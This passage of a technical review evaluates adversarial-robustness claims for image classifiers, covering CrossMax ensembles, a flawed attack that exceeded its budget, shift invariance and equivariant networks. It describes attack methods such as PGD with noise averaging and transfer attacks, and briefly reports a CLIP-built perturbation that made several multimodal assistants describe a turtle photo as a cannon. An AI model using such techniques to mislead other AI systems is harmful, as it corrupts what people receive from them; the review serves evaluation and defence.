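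1. From each row, subtract its highest score: Z_ic ← Z_ic − max over c of Z_ic.
2. From each column, subtract its highest remaining score: Z_ic ← Z_ic − max over i of Z_ic.
3. For each class, take the median of its column. When the predictors are layers of one network, take the second- or third-highest value instead, because the early layers are less accurate.

In the following example, an attacker has made the third predictor very confident that a cat is a car. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and car.

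| Predictor | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
| Second | 4, 3, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, −2 |
| Third (fooled) | 2, 1, 14 | −12, −13, 0 | −12, −12, 0 |

The averages of the original scores are 3.7, 2.3 and 5.7, so an ordinary ensemble predicts "car". The medians after step 2 are 0, −1 and −2, so CrossMax predicts "cat". To change that prediction, the attacker has to fool a second predictor.

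A plain median of the original scores would also have chosen "cat". The evidence for the two subtractions comes from experiments. With ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks and an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy was 4% with the plain median, 22% with CrossMax, and 0% with the subtractions in reverse order.

The second subtraction is hard to justify on other grounds. If all the predictors gave identical scores, it would set every entry to zero and every class would tie. CrossMax therefore depends on how the predictors differ, even when they agree on the answer.

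CrossMax also makes gradients less informative. In the example, the median for "car" comes from the second predictor, so a small change to the first predictor's scores would not affect it. The gradient therefore carries information about only some of the predictors at each step, and which ones can change as the scores move. Fort and Lakshminarayanan present this "cat-and-mouse" effect as an advantage. But k-winners-take-all networks had also hindered attacks by switching between units, and they still had adversarial examples.

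### The claim of 72%

The strongest version applies CrossMax twice, first across the layers of each network and then across three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, which runs two gradient attacks in sequence. These are their results for ResNet-152 at 8/255, without adversarial training.

| Dataset and design | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy left after both attacks |
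|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, resolution stack only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, with layer predictions | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks with layer predictions | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, resolution stack only | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, with layer predictions | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three networks with layer predictions | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

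The reported accuracy is always higher than the accuracy left after the attacks. It apparently comes from feeding the finished adversarial images back to the network, which draws fresh noise and classifies some of them correctly the second time. On CIFAR-100, the leading adversarially trained model scores about 42.7%, which is five points below the new design's reported accuracy but five points above its accuracy after the attacks.

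The CIFAR-10 result comes from 128 test images, of which the network classified 92 correctly. The standard error is about four points, so the result can't be distinguished from the record of 73.71%. With a little adversarial training, the reported scores rose to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. The networks needed no extra CIFAR images, but they had been pretrained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a reported score of 64.06%, which fell to 44.53% after both attacks.

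Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) had already found in *MORA* that standard attacks could not evaluate ensembles reliably. Their attack reweights the gradients of an ensemble's members, and it reduced the robustness of most of the earlier ensemble defences they tested to almost zero.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for gradient masking. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary mean, expecting robustness to collapse if that step had only been hiding the gradient. Accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and a mean with only the first subtraction reached 48.44%. But the test left the noise and random shifts in place, and these can mislead an attack even without CrossMax.

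### Attack images that people can read

The most striking evidence for the defence was visual. A gradient attack on an ordinary classifier produces what looks like noise, but attacks on the multi-resolution network produced pictures. One attack turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge that divided the fruit, and another gave a cloud a dark outline that made it look like snow on a mountain. Taking 400 gradient steps towards a class from a plain grey image produced a recognisable object.

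Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The idea is appealing because, if following the gradient towards "apple" produces apple-like shapes, the network seems to be using the features that people use, and an attacker would have to change those features visibly to change its answer.

But robustness requires that no perturbation within the budget fools the network, and a readable image shows only the result of one search. The examples also used large budgets, up to 128/255 for the pear and the cloud, which is sixteen times the standard 8/255. A meaningless pattern within the standard budget could still fool the same network.

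The resolution stack can also make gradients look meaningful by itself. Let D₁₆ stand for shrinking the image to 16×16 and enlarging it again, and let g₁₆ be the gradient with respect to that copy. The gradient that reaches the image is

∇ₓL = g₃₂ + D₁₆ᵀg₁₆ + D₈ᵀg₈ + D₄ᵀg₄.

The last term spreads each of its values over a block of roughly 8×8 pixels. Attacks on this network therefore tend to produce large, smooth shapes as well as fine detail, regardless of what the later layers have learned.

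In their own experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, none with a resolution stack, and wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224. With some noise and jitter added during the search, the attack again produced recognisable objects. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly named all eight they were shown. The classifiers were no harder to fool than before, so the readable images came from the way the search was set up.

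Readability did not track robustness across models either. In the same test, the multi-resolution network produced clear objects, while the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network produced only suggestive patterns. Yet the adversarially trained network was more robust. It scored about 42.7%, while the multi-resolution network scored 25.00% in its inventors' own evaluation, or 37.50% with light adversarial training.

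### An attack that exceeded its budget

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped break the k-winners-take-all network four years earlier.

The result was wrong, or at least much too strong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack before he and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop that December. He got different results, so he read the original code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes what he found.

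The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel value within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the limit from there, so it could add another 8/255. Fort measured maximum changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the limit was 160/255, enough to turn any photograph into uniform grey.

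Zhang confirmed the error on the day Fort raised it, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The error would have been easy to catch, since one line of code can compare the finished image with the original. A bug that makes an attack too weak is harder to find because the perturbations all stay within the allowed limit, and the only symptom is that the defence looks good. Near-zero accuracy may also have raised little suspicion because attacks had reduced so many earlier defences to that level.

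### The corrected attack

Zhang and colleagues fixed the error and published new results in February 2025. Within the proper budget, their attack reduced the released CIFAR-10 model from 61.8% to 10.9% and the CIFAR-100 model from 47.9% to 13.6%. They attribute the original scores to gradient masking by the random inputs and the ensembling rule. The corrected attack combines three standard remedies:

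- **More iterations.** Noisy gradients still point roughly the right way on average, but the attack makes slow progress and needs more steps than a standard test allows.
- **Transfer from a model without CrossMax.** The attacker builds adversarial images on a copy of the network that combines its predictions in a simpler way. All the layers can then contribute to the gradient at every step. The copy shares its weights with the target, so it is an unusually close stand-in.
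- **Averaging over the randomness.** The attack averages each gradient over many draws of the noise, shifts and colour changes, as Athalye and colleagues had done against random resizing.

The 10.9% accuracy remaining on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would give, so it is not evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the remaining 13.6% is clearly better than the 1% expected from guessing, though a stronger attack might lower it further.

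Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so their final figures have a standard error of about three points, which is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points. A more serious limitation is that they could attack only the released models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger ensembles or the adversarially trained versions, so no outside group has tested the claims of 72% and 78% with an adaptive attack.

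Fort objects that the released model was a quick demonstration. He ran his own adaptive attack, within the budget, on a stronger CIFAR-100 network that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20%. This result supports his view that the design has some real robustness, but it is less than half the 48% originally claimed for CIFAR-100 and about half the score of the best adversarially trained model.

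He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. At a lecture in November 2024, he asked the audience to classify two attacked images from a short list of classes. Most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. People can make such mistakes with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and Bartoldson and colleagues had estimated that this happens with about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images. But two chosen examples cannot show that it happens more often with this network, and a tenth of the images is too few to account for the gap between 20% and 48%.

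### Later work on the design

Jabary (2025) reached a similar verdict in an independent reproduction, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zurich. He first rebuilt the network from the paper, then switched to the inventors' code. He trained it with every combination of three techniques: random noise and jitter, random reordering of the resolutions, and light adversarial training. The best results needed all three, and reordering alone made the network less robust. In the harder tests, the layer ensemble did consistently better than the last layer. But Jabary concluded that robustness with no drawbacks requires adversarial training, which contradicts the original paper's main claim. His final evaluation covered only CIFAR-10, partly because the network needs a graphics processor with at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

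Ensembling has also had limited success in multimodal language models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders in one model and found that the least robust encoder limited the whole model's robustness. The study did not test CrossMax, which is designed to stop one bad member from deciding the outcome, but it suggests that adding members is a poor substitute for making each one robust.

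The resolution prior has had more success outside defence. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used it to generate pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They adjusted components at every resolution together until their sum had a high CLIP score for a description. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. Random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models produced the beginnings of a structure, and optimising at every resolution as well produced coherent images. The method does not require training an image generator and takes seconds on one graphics processor. Its images also have the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs, with power falling as the inverse square of spatial frequency.

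The same multi-resolution prior makes attacks transfer better between models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used openly available CLIP models to alter a photograph of a sea turtle until it matched the words "a cannon", which took about a minute of computation. At a perturbation budget of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. At 20/255, all four described a turtle. The attack probably transfers because different models share their large, meaningful features more than their responses to fine noise.

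It is an open question whether the resolution stack helps with shifted data. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concentrated on ℓ∞ attacks, but a network trained on blurred, noisy and spatially shifted copies of every image might well cope better with blurred or noisy photographs.

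## Shift invariance and shrinking margins

The multi-resolution defence shifts each copy of an image at random so that an object's exact position matters less. Convolutional networks are also designed to make position matter less, and this shift invariance is probably the most widely used structural prior. Ge, Singla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that it can make a network easier to attack.

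### A white dot and a black dot

Their example has two classes, each with a single image. One image shows a white dot on a grey background and the other a black dot in the same place. Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1. The margin, here the ℓ2 distance from an image to the classifier's decision boundary, measures robustness.

A linear classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. To fool it, an attacker has to fade the dot to grey, a change of size 1 however large the image is.

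Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot appears. The shifts are circular, so pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A white dot at position j gets the score wⱼ and a black dot gets −wⱼ, so with the boundary at zero, every weight must be positive. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the margin equals the smallest weight. With d pixels, the smallest weight is at most 1/√d, and it reaches that value only when all the weights are equal. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore adds up the pixels, which means it uses only average brightness, and its margin is 1/√d.

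A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so the ℓ2 margin falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker can reduce the total brightness to zero by darkening every pixel by 1/784 of the difference between white and grey, a change too small to notice. The margin falls even further in the ℓ∞ norm, from 1 to 1/784.

Ge and colleagues prove the same for any two classes of images. If a linear classifier scores every circular shift of an image x above some threshold, the average of those scores is above it too. Over all the shifts, each pixel value meets each weight once, so the average is

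(w₁ + … + w_d)(x₁ + … + x_d) / d,

which depends on the image only through its total brightness. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only if every image in one is brighter overall than every image in the other.

### From linear classifiers to networks

A non-linear classifier could do much better. For example, the rule "white if the largest pixel value plus the smallest is positive" works wherever the dot is. To fool it, an attacker has to fade the dot halfway and darken another pixel by the same amount, a change of about 0.71 for an image of any size. Whether the margin shrinks therefore depends on which rule training finds, not on shift invariance alone.

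A second theorem by Ge and colleagues shows that one kind of convolutional network learns the brightness rule. The network has a single convolutional layer, applies ReLU, averages each feature map over all positions and combines the averages. If it is infinitely wide, training it is equivalent to comparing a new image z with each training image through a fixed similarity function k, the neural tangent kernel. With only two training images, x and −x, the network chooses the more similar one. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives every pixel, the non-linear parts of the two similarities cancel:

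k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z·x.

The boundary is flat, and the margin for the dots stays at 1. In the convolutional network, the similarity is the average of k over all pairs of patches, so the difference becomes proportional to the total brightness of z times that of x, and the margin is again 1/√d.

Under the theorem, even a network that can draw curved boundaries can still end up with the flat, fragile one. The theorem assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms, and training images that are exact negatives of each other, without which the cancellation fails. Ge and colleagues also trained finite networks on the dots. An ℓ2 attack found adversarial examples at a distance close to 1 for the fully connected network and roughly 1/√d for the convolutional one, so for this task the result does not depend on infinite width.

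Other artificial data gave the opposite result. Ge and colleagues built signals of 2,000 values and measured the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. When each class consisted of 50 random vectors at right angles to one another, the distance was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the shift-invariant convolutional network. When one class consisted of waves with odd frequencies and the other of waves with even frequencies, the distance was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the convolutional one, making the convolutional network about twice as robust.

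A shifted random vector points in a new direction, so the shifted copies of each class spread through all 2,000 dimensions, whereas a shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. The waves also have an average value of zero, so the convolutional network cannot have used brightness to tell them apart. Invariance seems to do harm when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together, though Ge and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

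### Results on real images

Ge and colleagues compared real networks using a consistency score, the share of cases in which a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same label. The score comes from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019). AlexNet is an early convolutional network with large fully connected layers at the end, which make it more sensitive to position.

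| Dataset | Less shift-invariant | More shift-invariant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected networks | Networks with one convolutional layer | Similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected networks are more robust |
| SVHN | Fully connected networks | ResNets | The ResNets are much more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, consistency 34.79% | Five ResNets, over 75% | AlexNet starts lower but loses accuracy more slowly |
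| ImageNet | AlexNet, consistency 78.11% | ResNet, VGG and others, over 85% | AlexNet is the most robust |

Ge and colleagues plotted the accuracies under attack as curves and did not give exact figures. On the first three datasets, the advantage of the less invariant networks grew with the attack budget.

The results agree, but the networks differ in much more than shift invariance. AlexNet is shallower than ResNet-50 and much less accurate (56.55% against 76.16% on clean ImageNet images in Zhang's tests). Ge and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations, as the explanation because VGG networks without it were also less robust than AlexNet. They could not rule out depth or the many other differences. Because AlexNet is the only outlier, the ImageNet comparison provides little more than one data point.

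Another weakness is the attack, PGD with ten steps and a single random start, which could easily miss adversarial examples if a network's gradients were poor. None of the networks had adversarial training either, and ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks score about zero at the standard budgets, so on those datasets the comparison can only rank networks at smaller budgets. A cleaner test would change only how a network handles shifts.

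### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang had made such a change, though not to study attacks on pixel values. Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second value, and a shift of one pixel changes which values they keep. For example, a max-pooling layer that outputs the larger value of each successive pair turns the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1). If the signal shifts by one place, the output becomes (1, 1, 1, 1).

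Zhang's remedy is anti-aliasing, a standard technique in signal processing. The layer computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then discards every second value. With a blur that weights neighbouring values 1, 2 and 1, the two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer together. The table gives Zhang's results for a ResNet-50 with a slightly wider blur.

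| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Anti-aliased ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean accuracy | 76.16% | 77.04% |
| ImageNet, consistency under shifts | 89.20% | 91.31% |
| ImageNet-C, average accuracy | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet-P, answers that change from one frame to the next | 7.9% | 6.9% |

The network improved on 13 of the 15 types of corruption, most clearly on noise, pixelation and compression. The average gain is slightly larger than the VOneBlock's, and clean accuracy rose instead of falling. In a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the widest blur added about 12% to the running time.

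Training on shifted images provides much of the same gain in consistency as built-in blur. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images had a consistency of 88.1%. Adding the widest blur raised this to 98.1%, training on shifted images alone raised it to 96.6%, and doing both raised it to 98.8%. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of one of the blurs, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, because the training objective doesn't directly reward consistency.

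Anti-aliasing also protects against an attacker who can only shift the image. Zhang left its effect on ordinary adversarial examples for future work. It could reduce robustness to them, because greater invariance might shrink the margin, or improve it, because blurring removes some of the fine patterns that attacks exploit.

Blurring makes a network more consistent but not invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a one-pixel shift could still change an anti-aliased network's answer up to 20% of the time on images unlike the training images. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, achieved exact invariance with a layer that compares the values at even positions with those at odd positions and keeps the set with the larger norm. In the example, it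 keeps (1, 1, 1, 1) before and after the shift. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces this fixed rule with a learned one and reports 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

These guarantees hold only for circular shifts. When a camera moves, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that no network can guarantee the same answer if the object leaves the frame. Circular shifts do occur in panoramic cameras, and an object moving across a plain background has the same effect. For ordinary photographs, *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks are still not robust to small, realistic shifts. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel are also difficult. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer that loses at most about 2% of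 its accuracy, in relative terms, when an attacker can choose any circular shift of up to six pixels, or of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps, while ordinary versions lose 14% to 25%.

### When the label changes and the answer does not

A network can also be invariant to changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, describe invariance-based adversarial examples. These reverse the usual attack, because the attacker changes what the picture shows while the network's answer stays the same:

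f(x*) = f(x), although people give x* and x different labels.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a classifier can ignore changes that alter what an image shows. They used an invertible network, which can run backwards and recover an image exactly from its output. The output contains as many numbers as the image, but the network uses only 1,000 of them, as class scores for ImageNet, to classify. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search found such images for an ordinary ResNet-152 too.

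The architecture did not impose this invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the cross-entropy loss, which gives a network no reason to use more evidence than it needs to predict the training labels. In one test, they added a single pixel to every MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.80% of the test images, which lacked the pixel, because it had learned to ignore the digit itself. A loss function that penalises class information left in the outputs not used for classification reduced the invertible network's error rate on this test from 57.09% to 34.73%.

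### An attack on a proof

Training a network to resist small perturbations also makes it invariant, sometimes excessively. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with human judges.

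They used MNIST, where networks can withstand large ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the original towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%.

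One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right label never changes within the perturbation limit, and at 0.4 it often does.

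An adversarially trained network did no better. It scored 92% on the usual test at a budget of 0.3, but it gave the new label to none of the images whose label the program had changed within that budget. An undefended ResNet-18 got 33% of those images right. The 0% and 33% figures come from only about 20 images, but across a range of networks trained at increasing budgets, invariance-based attacks also succeeded more often on the networks that were more robust in the usual sense.

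No choice of ε avoids both kinds of error. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label. A network robust only up to ε* may still fail on larger perturbations that leave the label unchanged, and a network robust beyond ε* will give some images the wrong label. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as adding invisible noise. A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification itself, because the label of the nearest labelled example would then always be correct.

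At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, excessive invariance is a problem only for the attacked images that no longer fit their labels, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimated to be about a tenth of the total. A network with 100% robust accuracy would be too invariant because it would have to keep the old label on those images too.

### Choosing an invariance

An invariance is correct for a task if the transformation never changes the true label of any input the network will receive. Shift invariance suits a network that names the object in a photograph, but not one that decides which lane a car is in. Rotation invariance is riskier for digits, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Even a correct invariance can reduce the margin, as it does for the dots, where position doesn't affect the label.

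Teaching a network correct invariances can also keep it from learning false ones. MNIST digits are all centred and upright, so crude features such as the number of bright pixels predict the label unusually well, and large perturbations hardly change these features. Tramèr and colleagues made these shortcuts less reliable by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

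Training on both kinds of adversarial example is another partial remedy. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a small MNIST network on PGD examples at a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 88.9%, while its agreement with people on hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they added 500 invariance-based examples to each round of training, the network reached 79.0% under PGD and 71.0% on the altered digits. Ten people had to label those 500 examples because the generating program's labels were often wrong.

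## Networks with built-in rotation and scale symmetry

An ordinary convolutional network treats a shifted cup as the same pattern in a new place, but it has to learn separately what a cup looks like on its side. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution to quarter-turns and reflections, and later designs added other angles and changes of scale. The designer chooses a set of transformations, called a group. The structural prior is that patterns worth detecting in one version of an image are worth detecting in all its transformed versions.

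### Four orientations of every filter

The four quarter-turns (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) are the simplest group to build in, because turning a square image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels. The first layer applies every filter in all four orientations and produces four feature maps where an ordinary layer produces one. Suppose a filter responds to brightness that rises from left to right. Its turned copies respond to brightness that rises upwards, from right to left, and downwards. If the right half of an image is bright, the largest responses in the four maps might be

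(5, 0, 0, 0).

After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the top half of the image is bright and the responses are (0, 5, 0, 0). Each map has rotated with the image, and the order of the maps has shifted by one place. The maps are equivariant to rotation, just as those in ordinary convolution are equivariant to shifts in position.

Later layers have to preserve the pattern. They do so by using weights that depend only on the difference between two orientations:

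y_r = Σ_s W_(s−r) x_s,

where x_s is the input map for orientation s, y_r is the output map for orientation r, and the subtraction wraps round after four. In a full layer, each W is a small spatial filter that turns with r. If the inputs move one place along, so do the outputs. Such a layer can look for two edges at right angles and so detect a corner, whichever way the corner points. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a proof that every linear layer with this kind of equivariance is a group convolution, so designers have no other linear option.

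The last step takes the maximum or average of the feature values over all positions and four orientations. Turning the image by a quarter-turn only reorders these values, so the result is the same whatever weights the network has learned. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses this method to classify microscope images of tissue, which have no natural top or bottom. To outline a tumour, the network pools over orientations but keeps positions, so the outline turns with the image.

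Cohen and Welling also tried pooling over orientations after every layer. On rotated MNIST digits, this network beat an ordinary one but did significantly worse than a network that pooled only at the end. Early pooling discards the direction of each edge before the next layer, which makes a corner harder to tell from two parallel lines.

The guarantee can fail even for quarter-turns if a layer discards positions unevenly. For example, a layer that keeps every second column of a six-column map keeps columns 1, 3 and 5, but after a half-turn those places hold what were columns 6, 4 and 2. There is no guarantee for other angles. A turn of 10 degrees puts most pixels between grid positions, so a program has to blend neighbouring values. The turn also pushes the corners of the picture out of the frame. Harmonic Networks use filters built from circular waves to cover every angle, but they still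 have to work on a square grid.

Scale symmetry is harder to build in than symmetry under quarter-turns. Resizing blends pixels, and any list of scales has a smallest and a largest, whereas four quarter-turns return the picture to its original position. If a network processes each picture at half, normal and double size, and the object in the picture doubles in size, the network now receives the object at one, two and four times its original size. The half-size view has been replaced by a four-times view, so the network's outputs are not just a rearrangement of the old ones.

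### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, claim that symmetry also protects against attack. Their best result comes from a network with ten convolutional layers, all equivariant to 90-degree rotations, trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with an adversarially trained ordinary convolutional network.

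| ℓ∞ budget | Equivariant network, FGSM | Equivariant network, PGD | Adversarially trained network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.01% | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.03 | 67.09% | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 60.23% | 37.80% | 42.1% |
| 0.10 | 44.93% | 12.46% | no result |

The smallest budget is about a third of the usual 8/255 (0.031). The result of 52.37% at 0.03 is more surprising, because ordinarily trained networks score about zero there. It almost exactly matches what a well-trained ResNet-18 achieves on RobustBench with adversarial training, although that network was tested with AutoAttack.

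Wang and colleagues also built networks with equivariant layers only near the start. In the parallel design, an ordinary convolution and a quarter-turn convolution each process the image separately. A third branch can apply the same filters to several resized copies of the image. On undistorted images, the version with both rotation and scale branches was the most robust of these mixed designs. On CIFAR-100, it kept 29.62% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.01, compared with 2.49% for the ordinary network. At a limit of 0.04, it kept 6.04%. A cascaded design, which applies the different kinds of layer in sequence, had almost no accuracy under PGD at the larger limits.

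The ranking changes on corrupted images. The next table shows accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10-C images, averaged over 19 types of corruption. The paper does not name the attack.

| Network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| With rotation branch | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
| With rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

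The rotation branch nearly doubles accuracy at the smallest budget, but accuracy falls below 1% at 0.03. Adding the scale branch makes the network worse than the ordinary one. Even on images that are only brighter or darker, it scores 8.38% at 0.01, compared with 14.79% for the ordinary network. If the scale branch had taught the network features that are hard to disturb, a change of brightness should not remove the whole advantage. Poor gradients on the undistorted images could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this. The table also doesn't measure how well the networks handle corruption alone, because every column includes an attack.

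Wang and colleagues ran only FGSM and PGD, and do not report the number of PGD steps. They did not run transfer attacks, gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, attacks adapted to the architecture, or AutoAttack. Those tests had exposed most of the false claims about other structural priors, so 52.37% is best treated as an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower considerably.

An earlier study, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo's *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), found no such benefit. It tested three rotation-equivariant designs, including a 44-layer CIFAR-10 network equivariant to quarter turns, against FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Both attacks fooled the equivariant networks almost every time, as they did the ordinary ones. The paper gives no perturbation budget for either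 attack, so the perturbations may have been large enough to hide a modest difference, though one as large as Wang and colleagues report should still have been visible.

### Equal gradients can still be large

The theory behind the claim starts from a correct observation. Let g(x) be the margin by which the score of the correct class leads the score of a rival. If T is a quarter-turn and the network is invariant to it, then g(Tx) = g(x). Since T only rearranges pixels, differentiating gives

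‖∇g(Tx)‖ = ‖∇g(x)‖.

The gradient therefore has the same size at all four rotated copies of an image. But robustness depends on how large the gradient is, and the equation holds for large gradients as well as small ones. For example, the classifier that tells a white dot from a black dot by total brightness is unaffected by rotation, because rotating an image doesn't change the sum of its pixels. The gradient of that sum is the same everywhere, yet an invisible change in brightness can still fool the classifier.

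In their proof, Wang and colleagues then wrongly conclude that the largest gradient anywhere near an image x or its rotated copies equals the gradient at x. That neighbourhood also contains all the perturbed images, and the symmetry does not relate their gradients to the gradient at x.

A second theorem divides perturbations into those that move the image in the direction of a rotation and all others. For the others, according to the proof, the equivariant structure "offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient". With quarter-turns, the rotated copies of an image are four isolated points, so every small perturbation is in this unconstrained group. If the network were invariant to rotation by any angle, rotation would account for only one of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem is therefore closer to an argument that symmetry leaves a network open to attack.

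Wang and colleagues state their robustness bounds in terms of CLEVER, a score that another group introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). CLEVER starts from a valid guarantee. If the margin g changes by at most L per unit of perturbation throughout a neighbourhood, then no perturbation smaller than

g(x) / L

within that neighbourhood can let the rival class overtake. With a lead of 2 and L = 50, the answer is safe up to 0.04. For ℓ∞ attacks, L is the largest sum of absolute gradient values at any point in the neighbourhood, the same sum that measured the attacker's power over a linear classifier.

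Nobody can check every point, so CLEVER computes gradients at random points and records the largest. It then fits a curve to these maxima and takes the curve's upper end as L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) identifies the curve as a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a definite maximum. But if the gradient reaches 200 in a small region that the sample misses, the guaranteed distance is only 0.01, while CLEVER still reports about 0.04. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats Ian Goodfellow's objection that the method gives only a statistical approximation of the bound. Masked gradients make the estimate less reliable, because a random sample of slopes misses sudden jumps between them. Wang and colleagues call their bounds "certified", but a CLEVER score is an estimate and does not prove anything about any particular image.

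### More invariance, less robustness

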